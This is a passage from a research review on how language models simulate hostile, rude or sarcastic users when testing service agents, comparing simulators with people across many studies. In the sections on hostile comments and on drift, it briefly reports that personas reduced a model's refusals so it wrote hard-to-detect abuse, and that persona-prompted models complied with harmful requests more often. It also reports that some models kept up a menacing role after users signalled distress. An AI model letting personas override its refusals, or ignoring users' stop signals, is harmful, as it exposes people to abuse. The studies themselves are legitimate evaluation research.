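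The penalties for individual traits also cast doubt on the idea that models struggle only with traits that clash with their safety training. If that were true, loyalty should be easy to play, but loyal paragons had an average penalty of 3.43 and loyal villains 3.74, compared with 3.33 for cruel villains. However, each penalty belongs to a character with several traits, so a loyal character may have lost points for something else, which makes the figures weak evidence about which traits cause the trouble.

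Fiction is also a poor substitute for ordinary hostility. Novelists design villains to drive a plot, and the books may be in the models' training data, so a model that plays Joffrey perfectly might still be unconvincing as an angry passenger whose flight has been cancelled.

### Choosing the hostile option

A hostile persona should affect what a character does as well as how it talks. *SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 153 branching stories that screenwriters wrote by hand. The model plays the main character and picks the next line at each branch, usually from two options. In each ending, the character either achieves their goal or doesn't. Twenty graduate students also played samples of the stories. The table compares the average success rates, in percent, of the students and DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, on the original Chinese version.

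| Kind of story | People | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial (cooperation, negotiation, assistance and altruism) | 64.9 | 54.3 |
| Competition | 55.0 | 32.2 |
| Antisocial: "induction" | 65.0 | 26.9 |
| Antisocial: "conflict" | 37.5 | 30.5 |

Both antisocial kinds of story involve harming other people's interests, but the name "induction" suggests manipulating someone rather than fighting them. The model trailed people by 38 points on induction stories but by only 7 on open conflict. This agrees with the Moral RolePlay result that scheming is harder for models than aggression. However, there are only ten stories of each kind, so a few unusual ones could produce much of the difference.

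To find out why models failed, Chen and colleagues labelled every option as positive, neutral or negative behaviour. They then looked at stories with a single successful ending that people had reached and models had missed. Where models and people chose differently, models picked positive behaviour more often, even though it kept them from reaching the goal. Selecting stories that models had failed makes kindness look more harmful to success than it usually is, but the preference for positive options also appeared across the full set. A simulated customer with the same habit might thank the shop for its offer and take the store credit, when a stubborn refusal would have got the money back.

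These models had a goal that called for unkindness, but no instruction to be unkind. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests more generally whether an assigned trait governs a model's choices when nobody mentions it. It puts each trait in a profile with hundreds of other personal details, then gives the model an everyday errand, such as ordering dinner as a vegan when nobody has brought up diet. The 2,460 tasks use surveys, chats, websites and desktop programs, and ordinary code checks most of the results.

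The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of the tasks. Huang and colleagues also compared six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios that existed in all four forms. The models passed 37.9% to 64.3% of these scenarios in every form. These rates are low partly because a model had to pass each scenario four times. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the six, passed 80.0% to 89.3% of the scenarios in each form separately. If its failures had been independent across forms, it would have passed about 52% in all four, but it passed 64.3%.

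Chat was the hardest test format for 15 of the 20 models. A scripted chat partner keeps tempting the persona to abandon its preference, such as by suggesting salmon to a vegan. For traits involving food, the median pass rate fell from 81.2% in surveys to 49.3% in chats. A polite customer-service agent that keeps offering compromises may put similar pressure on an angry persona. The strongest models can resist such pressure, since GPT-6 Astra did as well in chats as in surveys on the matched scenarios.

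More than half of the tasks concern interests such as sport, food or media, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well a model plays hostile people. People who build dialogue tests also usually name the hostile trait and tell the model to act on it, which should be easier than acting on a detail in a long profile that the prompt doesn't mention.

### Caricature

A model can also overdo a trait, producing a caricature that shows the trait more often or more strongly than real people with that trait do. In *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Jun and Lee (2025) had four small models generate roughly 58,000 dialogues between speakers with short profiles. Some profiles contained only negative sentences and others only positive ones. Jun and Lee concluded that models put too much of a negative profile into the conversation, which led to contradictions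 and made the dialogue less coherent.

Contradictions, measured automatically, made up 9.9% to 14.7% of the relevant cases with negative profiles, depending on the model, and 5.8% to 9.8% with positive ones. The rate for the original profiles, which were not sorted by tone, was 10.6% to 16.1%, and it was higher than the rate for negative profiles in three of the four models. Human raters also found the negative dialogues slightly more coherent than the original ones, at 2.12 against 2.01 on a three-point scale. Negative profiles therefore seem to be about as hard as the original ones, while positive profiles seem unusually easy.

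"Negative" here means gloomy. The sentences include "I am bloated" and "I'm too short", which don't attack anyone. The study shows how a model can cram a profile into a conversation, but it doesn't measure caricature directly, because that would require dialogues by real people with the same traits. An angry persona could similarly mention its anger in every message, which would give the tested system far more clues than a real customer would.

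### Drifting back to politeness

Some personas fade during a conversation. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, gave three models 100 scripted conversations, each with 100 user messages. The models answered every message in their ordinary style, as a sarcastic assistant and as a cold, impersonal one. A model judge calibrated against human ratings scored the replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as inappropriate language and empathy. The table shows the average distance between each persona's scores and the same model's scores for its ordinary replies.

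| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini lost about 60% of their sarcasm, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept nearly all of it. Across the three models, sarcasm declined more than twice as much in conversations about money, medicine or mental health as in those about entertainment.

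Drift has two main explanations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work suggesting that the model attends less to its instructions as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. Sarcasm faded much faster than coldness in two of the models, and coldness faded faster in Gemini. If weaker attention to instructions were the only cause, both personas should fade at a similar rate in the same model. The judge used different scales for the two personas, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training matters as well as conversation length.

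*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found the same pattern in how models respond to harmful requests. Models with a persona were at first more likely to comply than models without one, but their refusal rate moved closer to that of the other models as the conversation continued.

Reani and colleagues had models play a sarcastic assistant, although developers had trained the models to be polite in the assistant role. The models may sustain sarcasm better, or worse, when they play a customer. Most test dialogues are also much shorter than the 100 turns over which DeepSeek-V3's score for inappropriate language fell by 2.91 points. If the decline were steady, the score would fall by only about 0.3 points in ten turns. It may not be steady, since both 2026 papers cite an earlier study that found significant drift within eight rounds. *Attractor States* also cites a finding that instructions encouraging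 debate made personas less stable, which suggests that quarrelsome personas may be less stable too.

### Machine-written abuse that is hard to detect

*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gave language models personas for writing harmful comments in Reddit discussions. Each persona has a background, such as an age and favourite forums, and a strategy, such as shocking people. The personas helped to reduce refusals. Without one, GPT-4o refused to write abusive comments so often that its output contained only 152 different words, compared with 2,152 with personas.

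Four automatic detectors caught an average of 31% of the new abusive comments, compared with 63% of those in CADD, the existing collection that supplied the categories of abuse. They caught 13.5% of the new comments based on trolling strategies, compared with 24% and 29% in two existing collections. The new comments are therefore useful for finding what detectors miss.

Hostile comments written by language models could be harder to detect because they are less realistic. Lee, Shin and colleagues acknowledge that safety training may keep models from writing openly aggressive comments, which are usually the easiest to catch. Suppose a detector catches 90% of open insults and 20% of veiled ones. It would catch 55% of a collection in which half the insults are open, but only 27% of one in which a tenth are. The second collection would seem about twice as hard, even though its open and veiled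 insults are no harder to recognise than those in the first. If half of real insults are open, the second collection is also less realistic.

Human readers could recognise the trolling comments as harmful. Five annotators judged 100 comments, and their majority verdict was right for 96% of them. But half of the comments came from personas told to be helpful, which made the harmful ones easy to spot, and the annotators did not have to judge whether a person or a machine had written each comment. One persona with an interest in military history joined a discussion of Korean pop stars' usernames and compared them to "naming conventions used by North Korean hackers". A real troll might write that, or the model might just be mentioning the persona's assigned interest. Mixing such comments with real ones and asking readers to tell them apart would be a better test of realism.

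### Models from 2026

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) had three models play a menacing character in a game while another model played the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of the conversations. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B instead carried on after the user had signalled discomfort or a wish to stop, in 58% and 62% of the conversations respectively. These latest results don't show whether models have become better at playing hostile people.

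These figures come from a program that searches for situations in which a model breaks its rules, so they don't estimate how often ordinary players would see such failures. Claude's lapses occurred mostly when players used the game's controls to interrupt the scene or step outside the story. The character's rules require it both to stay in role and to respect safety signals, and a model that leaves the role when a player interrupts may be prioritizing the safety signals. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-32B date from 2025, so the study provides little evidence about the newest models.

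Models have improved at keeping to personas in general. In AgentPersonaBench, Claude Opus 5 passed 61.7% of the chat tasks and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 79.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 71.4% of all tasks and GPT-6 Sol passed 76.0%. It is unknown whether models have also improved at playing selfish and deceitful characters, because the Moral RolePlay study covers only models from 2025 or earlier. The most direct test would be to run the study's 800 characters on current models with the same judge.

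A builder who needs a hostile speaker now can get some improvement by choosing the model carefully. GLM-4.6 scored 2.96 as a villain and Qwen3-Max scored 2.33, a difference slightly larger than the average gap between hero and villain scores.

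## Comparisons of simulated speakers with people given the same task

Researchers can test how lifelike a simulated customer is by giving a person the same instructions and having both talk to the same agent. The teams that built impatient simulators in Seoul and at Collinear AI did not run this test. Most of the studies that do run it do not specify the simulated speaker's temper, but they measure politeness, anger and success. The simulated speakers were politer than people in customer service conversations but angrier in a staged quarrel.

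### People in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had 451 people and 31 language models play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks. Three people attempted each task, which produced 495 human conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its turns as the customer, compared with 15.3% for people. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In a task to return an air purifier, the person identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273", could not say which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent had the wrong flight booking on screen. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised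 and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip.

Most of the general-purpose models made the agent's job easier than people did. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with a simulator. The Carnegie Mellon team attributed this to simulated customers who volunteer information, go along with mistakes and never become really frustrated. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and volunteering information has nothing to do with temper. A friendly customer who writes only "Daiki Johnson 80273" leaves the agent as much to find out as a hostile customer who writes the same thing.

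### The User-Sim Index

The team combined its measurements into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Much of it rests on a simple comparison of rates called the Dice score. If a simulator shows some feature at rate *M* and people show it at rate *H*, then

Dice = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

On this measure, equal rates score 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6, and its short turns score 6.7.

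A simulator that was polite in just 4.8% of its turns would score almost the same, 47.8, so a low score can mean too much politeness or too little. The score also compares only averages. If half of all real customers were polite in every turn and the other half never were, a simulator whose customers were all polite in half their turns would score 100, even though none of them behaved like a real customer. And because the program looks for particular words, it would count "Thanks for nothing" as polite, and the customer with the lost kettle could be sarcastic throughout without being counted as frustrated.

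The index is the average of six numbers. Four are average Dice scores, for style, for how the customer gives out information, for clarification (including doubt and pushback) and for reactions to errors. The fifth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The last is based on calibration error, which compares success rates. The team sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

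ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) |*s*ᵦ − *p*ᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of tasks in group *b*, *N* is the total, and *s*ᵦ and *p*ᵦ are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people.

Comparing success rates within groups of tasks reveals differences that cancel out in the overall average. Suppose the agent succeeds with people on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and with a simulator on 60% and 70%. If there are as many easy tasks as hard ones, both averages are 65%, but the calibration error is 0.30 because the rates differ by 30 percentage points in each group.

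| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with one another | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
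| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote less like a person than almost any other model, but its calibration error was as low as the error between different groups of people. A simulator can evidently talk quite unlike a customer and still estimate the agent's success rate well. A company that only wants that rate may not need to make its simulated customers ruder.

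More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. All 31 models are older than today's flagships, but these results give no reason to assume the newest models would do better.

These success rates come from τ-bench's program, and people often disagreed with its results. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as successes, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program also does not distinguish completing a task from correctly refusing a request that company policy forbids. It passed 81% of the conversations in which people said the agent had clearly explained a policy that prevented success.

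### Asking for a more difficult customer

One remedy is to tell the simulator how people differ from it. The Carnegie Mellon team tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 of the tasks. In a new persona prompt, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. The rates in the table are percentages of the customer's turns, except in the second row, which gives the percentage of the customer's words that came in the first two turns.

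| Measure | People | Ordinary prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite words | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Words in the first two turns | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Clarifying questions | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Uncertainty | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Dashes | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Emotion | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Changes of approach | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

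The first three features moved towards the human rates, but the index fell. Most of the fall came from worse calibration and a drop in the score for reactions to errors, from 73.6 to 50.1. Although the prompt asked for frustration, GPT-5-mini expressed emotion less often than before.

People expressed emotion in only 1.3% of their turns, and the ordinary simulator matched that rate. In these tasks, people were curt far more often than openly upset. A persona told to insult the agent would have made the simulated customer less lifelike, even if it had lowered the agent's success rate to the level seen with people.

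The trial is too small to rule out that better prompts would work, as the team acknowledges. If each conversation had about eight customer turns, the fall in emotion from 1.3% to 0.7% means a drop from roughly five turns to three. Calibration is also noisy on so few tasks. With its ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini had an error of 0.18 on these 50 tasks and 0.10 on all 165. Still, the result shows that a builder who fixes one feature has to measure the others again.

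*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports a closer match to people using PPol, a method that generates a range of personas for the simulator. PPol's simulated customers used polite language at a rate of 0.14, compared with 0.15 for people and 0.50 for the basic simulator. They wrote 11.4 words per turn, compared with 9.2 for people and 54.6 for the basic simulator. Averaged over 19 features, PPol's customers covered 79% of the human distribution and the basic simulator's covered 56%. This comparison uses whole distributions, so it can detect a lack of variety that a Dice score would not show.

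PPol's customers were also less emotional than the basic simulator's, with a rate of emotional expression of 0.012 compared with 0.100. The rate for people was 0.008. Ordinary simulators can evidently exaggerate distress as well as politeness. In one of the Carnegie Mellon conversations about exchanging a luggage set, GPT-4o's customer exclaims "Ugh, can't anything go right?" and wonders about being cursed. The person given the same task only asks whether the exchange is possible.

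In the Carnegie Mellon study, the only simulators that made the agent fail more often than people did were the four that developers had specially trained to imitate users or behave like people, including UserLM-8B and HumanLM-opinion. The team attributes the low success rates to the models' inability to follow complicated instructions, and their index scores of 46.9 to 67.2 support that. UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent, which would derail a booking however well the real agent understood people. It also packed nearly twice as many names, numbers and codes into each turn as people did. The lower success rates are therefore not a sign of realism, and a hostile persona that brings the success rate down to the human level is not necessarily realistic either.

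### Differences between groups of people

"People" is also too broad a standard for judging simulated speakers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o was the agent and also played the simulated customers. Polite expressions appeared in 39.2% of the simulated customers' turns and 19.9% of people's. The simulated customers also asked questions about twice as often as people did.

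The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who said they mostly spoke Standard American English, and in 39.4% with black Americans who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second rate is based on only 22 people. The overall difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

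Politeness cannot explain the difference between the two groups, which used polite expressions in 19.1% and 19.7% of their turns and wrote equally long messages. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of the second group's conversations, compared with 25.2% of the first group's. A misunderstanding would produce this kind of error, and the error did not become more common when the Seoul team's users lost their temper. A company worried that its agent doesn't understand some customers may therefore learn more from testing different dialects than from testing insults. The study cannot show whether the dialect itself was responsible, because race and dialect always went together and the participants reported their own dialect.

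Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations in which a person played the customer and 45 in which a simulator did. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. People misread their instructions or followed only part of them. A simulator that follows its instructions faithfully does not reproduce these errors, even if it is made angry.

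Results with simulated customers also poorly predicted which tasks were hard. On the tasks that the agent had failed all five times with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose tasks with five failures, and such tasks tend to be easier than they look. An agent with a 10% chance of succeeding at a task will still fail five times in a row 59% of the time. But this selection effect is unlikely to account for a success rate of 30.8%.

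Seshadri and colleagues then told the simulator to use polite expressions no more than once or twice per conversation. Success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three conversations out of 90 (18 tasks, each run five times), which may well be chance. Calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 6.2 for Indians and 4.2 for Kenyans, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerians. All of these groups were about equally polite, so if excess politeness had been the main fault, reducing it should have helped with all of them.

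### A simulator trained on real customers

The simulators that came closest to real customers learned from real customers' conversations. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used chats between shoppers and merchants' service agents on a mobile app. Several of the researchers work at Kuaishou, the company behind DialogBench. The study measured whether the shopper gave the merchant contact details, which 51.24% of the real shoppers in the test set did.

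A small model was trained in two stages. In the first, it learned to reproduce real shoppers' messages from 8,040 conversations, along with Claude 4.5 Sonnet's estimates of how interested the shopper was at each turn. In the second, it held whole conversations with an assistant and was rewarded for ending with the same level of interest as the real shopper and for showing a similar pattern of interest along the way, allowing for differences in pace.

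Chen, Pan and colleagues showed judges pairs of conversations, one with a real shopper and one with a simulated shopper who had the same profile. The judges picked out the real one 49.50% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. When ordinary language models played the shopper, the judges were right over 98% of the time. Those models were recognizable because they were too tidy, too informative and too cooperative, and because they stepped out of character in about 40% of conversations.

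| Simulated shopper | Judges who found the real one | Shoppers who gave contact details |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language models | over 98% | 5.8% to 79.7% |
| TRACER, first stage only | 61.80% | 12.2% |
| TRACER, both stages | 49.50% | 50.5% |

The middle row is the most useful for building personas. After the first stage, judges already had trouble recognising the simulated shoppers, but only about one in eight of them gave contact details, compared with half of the real shoppers. Learning to imitate customers' writing had not taught the model to make decisions as they do. The raters who found the Seoul team's impatient user convincing were likewise judging its writing, so their verdict is little evidence of whether it would accept a refund or leave when a real customer would.

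The finished simulator made the same choice as the shopper it was imitating in 79.2% of cases. It also ranked seven assistants in nearly the same order as people who played shoppers did (a rank correlation of 0.955).

None of this shows that TRACER can play an angry customer. The conversations were about buying something, and refunds or lost parcels probably provoke more anger. Chen, Pan and colleagues also filtered out inappropriate and potentially harmful content before their experiments. This reasonable precaution may have removed the worst-tempered shoppers, and a model trained on the rest would have little chance to learn from them. The method should work for hostility given suitable complaint records.

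### A quarrel over a basketball shirt

The evidence on anger comes mostly from *KODIS* (2025), a collection of staged disputes intended partly for evaluating AI's social competence. In these disputes, a buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant shirt for a terminally ill nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. Each side has posted an insulting review of the other, and they argue by text about a refund, the reviews and who should apologise. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) points out that anger can encourage compromise in ordinary bargaining but provokes retaliation in a dispute.

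Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, compared 248 of the human disputes with 250 disputes simulated by each of four models, with the same model playing both sides. Each simulated speaker had a personality based on the five traits psychologists commonly measure, and these personalities were chosen so that their mix resembled that of the human participants. The prompt described each personality with 15 adjectives, using "very" or "a bit" to set the strength.

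The researchers compared wording by counting ten kinds of words, and strategy by sorting statements into types, such as proposals, appeals to rules, and threats or accusations. An automatic classifier scored the anger in each message from 0 to 1. They compared how anger rose and fell using dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes one curve to line it up with another and then measures the remaining distance. In the table, a smaller gap means the model was closer to people. Each model's anger level is its reported gap added to the human average.

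| Measure | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average anger | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Gap in course of anger | – | 0.195 | 0.465 | 0.345 | 0.363 |
| Gap in strategy | – | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.018 |
| Gap in words linked to strategy | – | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| Gap in words linked to disputes | – | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.021 |
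| Average rounds | 5.5 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.3 |
| Ended with someone walking away | 13% | 22% | 18% | 53% | 0% |

All four models were angrier than people, which seems to contradict the customer-service results. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. A τ-bench customer usually has a routine task to complete, while the dispute prompt includes a dying young nephew and an exchange of insults. The villain tests suggest that models play open aggression better than scheming, so they can express a lot of anger with that material. People may not bother to act angry when they know the nephew is invented.

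The classifier may also account for some of the measured anger. In one conversation between two copies of Claude, the buyer writes "I understand we both feel hurt" and offers to take down a review in return for an apology. The classifier scored this message 0.83 for anger. The message mentions hurt and name-calling, but most readers would call it conciliatory. Models that restate their grievances in full sentences could score higher than people who type a few angry words.

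Claude's speakers showed the most anger and used the mix of strategies closest to that of humans, but none of their disputes ended with someone walking away. Somebody left in 13% of human disputes, while Gemini's speakers gave up in more than half of theirs. If a company used both models to simulate angry customers, its agent would face one customer who keeps complaining and another who often leaves, even with the same persona in the prompt.

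People also varied more from one another than the simulated speakers did. The gap measures can hide this, because Kwon and colleagues calculated most of them as the average absolute difference between models and people minus the average absolute difference among people. Suppose half of all people have an anger level of 0 and the other half 10. Two people chosen at random differ by 5 on average. A model that is always at 5 also differs from everyone by 5, so its gap is zero, although no person behaves that way. GPT-4.1 varied more than most models, which makes its good result for the course of anger more believable.

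### Personality traits that work differently in models

Even if simulated speakers were as angry as people on average, they would be misleading if their personality traits affected them differently than the same traits affect people. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, using the same 248 human disputes and new simulations by GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates each trait's effect on a result while holding the other traits fixed.

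More neurotic people (those more prone to worry and emotional upset) were less likely to accept an offer, and people facing a neurotic opponent were more likely to accept one. None of the three models showed this pattern. In all three, more agreeable simulated speakers got worse deals, by 2.5 to 4.5 points on a 100-point scale for each step in the trait. Among people, no trait predicted how good a deal they got. Agreeable speakers played by GPT-4o mini or Claude also escalated less often, a link that did not appear among people.

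One pattern found in people did also appear in the speakers played by GPT-4o mini and Gemini: those who were more extraverted used more threats, accusations and appeals to rules.

The human patterns are rather uncertain. Kwon and colleagues tested ten personality measures (five for the speaker and five for the opponent) against nine results, giving 90 possible links. At the usual significance threshold, four or five would look significant by chance alone, and seven were significant in the human data. Some of the mismatches between models and people may therefore reflect noise in the human data. The result for agreeableness is more robust. The human estimate was 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.6 to +4.0. If the trait scales are comparable, the effects in GPT-4o mini and Gemini, both below −4, are well outside that range, while Claude's is just inside it.

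Kwon and colleagues also found that people usually argued about the facts first and moved on to needs, proposals and concessions later. Most of the models made proposals straight away and conceded early. Kwon and colleagues interpreted this as a lack of flexibility, but their prompt told the models to offer a trade-off whenever they rejected an offer and to negotiate over at least three issues. If the human participants had no such instructions, the prompt alone could produce much of the difference. GPT-4o mini answered calm messages with threats or appeals to rules more readily than people did, while Claude rarely did so, even though both models had the same prompt.

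Another experiment had a similar result for agreeableness. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated encounters with a parallel study of 290 people. In some encounters, a job candidate bargained with an AI hiring manager over salary and a starting date. In others, the AI had a reason to hide something. For example, an AI sales agent earned more if it didn't mention a product's faults. GPT-4o played the simulated humans, with extraversion and agreeableness set to high or low.

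In the simulated job negotiations, the candidate's personality had the strongest effects, and agreeable candidates won fewer points. With people, personality mattered much less than how the researchers had set up the AI. Showing people the AI's reasoning had the largest effects, which were mixed. People who saw the reasoning tended to find the AI less truthful, even where a model judging the same conversation rated it more truthful.

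The weak effect of agreeableness in people is hard to interpret, because only 25 of the 290 participants counted as disagreeable, and one of the job negotiations had only four of them. Extraversion is a fairer comparison, because 118 participants counted as high and 172 as low, and its effects were also weaker than those of the AI's design. Cohen and colleagues did not run significance tests, so these comparisons are only of estimated strength. They also cite earlier work that repeated 156 psychological experiments with language models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but the effects were two to three times as large as in people.

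Some test builders create quarrelsome customers with a low agreeableness score, as in *AgentWorld*, or with a trait word in the prompt. If models exaggerate the trait's effect, the gap between an agent's scores with agreeable and disagreeable customers will be too large, even when each conversation sounds plausible.

### People who were also playing a part

Most of the people in these comparisons were also playing a role. The Carnegie Mellon participants had no real flight to catch, so they lost nothing if the agent cancelled the wrong one. They also received the same character notes as the simulators and had to pretend to be sad or impatient when the notes described such a customer. Seshadri and colleagues removed such notes and told participants to behave naturally, but still assigned them goals in fictional situations involving the shirt, the nephew and the job offers.

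The selection of conversations may have made the actors seem even tamer. The Carnegie Mellon team had GPT-5 rate how well each person had played the role and answered the survey, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers considered good. Someone who got fed up and stopped trying, as many real customers do, might look like a careless participant.

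*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* examined records of real customers and found that they wrote mostly about deliveries and problems after a purchase, in direct and often emotional language, while simulated users relied on polite phrases. Simulated users could therefore differ more from real customers than from paid actors, at least after something has gone wrong. However, actors could also exaggerate anger that they would hide in a real shop.

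The TRACER data could be used to compare actors with real customers, which would help settle this. Chen, Pan and colleagues already had people play shoppers in 100 situations, but compared them with the simulator rather than with real shoppers. If the actors, talking to the same assistant, gave their contact details about as often as the real shoppers in those situations had, the other studies' reliance on actors would be easier to accept. Anger would need a separate test, in which actors and real customers complained about the same kinds of failure.

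## Who decides what a hostile or sarcastic remark meant

A manager might say "Great, you're on time again" sarcastically to an employee who has just arrived twenty minutes late, or sincerely to one who used to be late and has improved. A real manager, or an actor playing one, would know which meaning was intended even if listeners disagreed, so a researcher could ask. A machine-written dialogue has no speaker who intended either meaning, so the answer key records whichever one the model assigned.

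### Answer keys without a speaker

Answer keys that fix what a simulated character meant can be defended by comparison with fiction. Readers of a novel can usually tell when a character is being sarcastic, although the character doesn't exist, because the novelist has put clues in the story. A model can supply similar clues, for example by having an employee arrive late before the manager makes a sarcastic remark. Fixing the meaning also makes scoring exact, because every item has one agreed answer.

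Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, makes a similar case for ContentBench, a test of 1,000 short posts about academic research. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. The same two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then independently sorted them into sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure. Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed. Haman argues that labels from small teams of people contain mistakes, so a tested model that disagrees with a unanimous key has probably made a real error. One post lavishly praises a classroom trial that raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100, and only 11 of 59 tested models recognised the sarcasm.

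When other models supply the labels, a test may reward agreement with their conventions. Haman's prompt defined sarcasm as praise intended as criticism, typically exaggerated praise of weak evidence. A tested model could do well by applying that formula, but people can be sarcastic without exaggerating, and an enthusiastic student might sincerely praise a weak study. Requiring the three labeling models to agree doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Haman also checked every label, but someone who can see a proposed label may accept a reading they would not have reached alone.

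Google's models took the top four places, agreeing with the key on 99.2% to 99.8% of posts, and a Google model had helped to write and label those posts. But models from Zhipu, Alibaba and Meta, which had no model on the jury, scored 98.4% to 98.7%, so any advantage from belonging to the same family as a jury model was small. Conventions that all language models share would not show up in this comparison.

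A better check is to have people answer the items without seeing the key. The experts who took DialogBench matched GPT-4's key on 96% of the intent questions, so readers could recover most of the intentions the model had stipulated. This supports the defence from fiction better than agreement among models does. It also means that the items were unusually clear, unlike much real sarcasm.

### Sarcasm as its authors meant it

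*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) relied on the writers of tweets to say which ones they had meant sarcastically. Each Twitter user supplied one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones they had posted, explained the sarcasm, and rephrased the sarcastic tweet sincerely. After quality checks, the collection had 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others. Three outside readers then labelled each tweet in the test portion, and the majority label served as the measure of how readers perceived it.

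| | Readers thought it sarcastic | Readers thought it sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they considered sarcastic were not meant that way. The second figure depends on the share of tweets that were sarcastic, which was only about one in five. If half had been sarcastic, and readers had misjudged each kind of tweet as often as they did here, about 16% of the tweets they considered sarcastic would not have been meant that way.

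The readers also disagreed with one another. Oprea and Magdy measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

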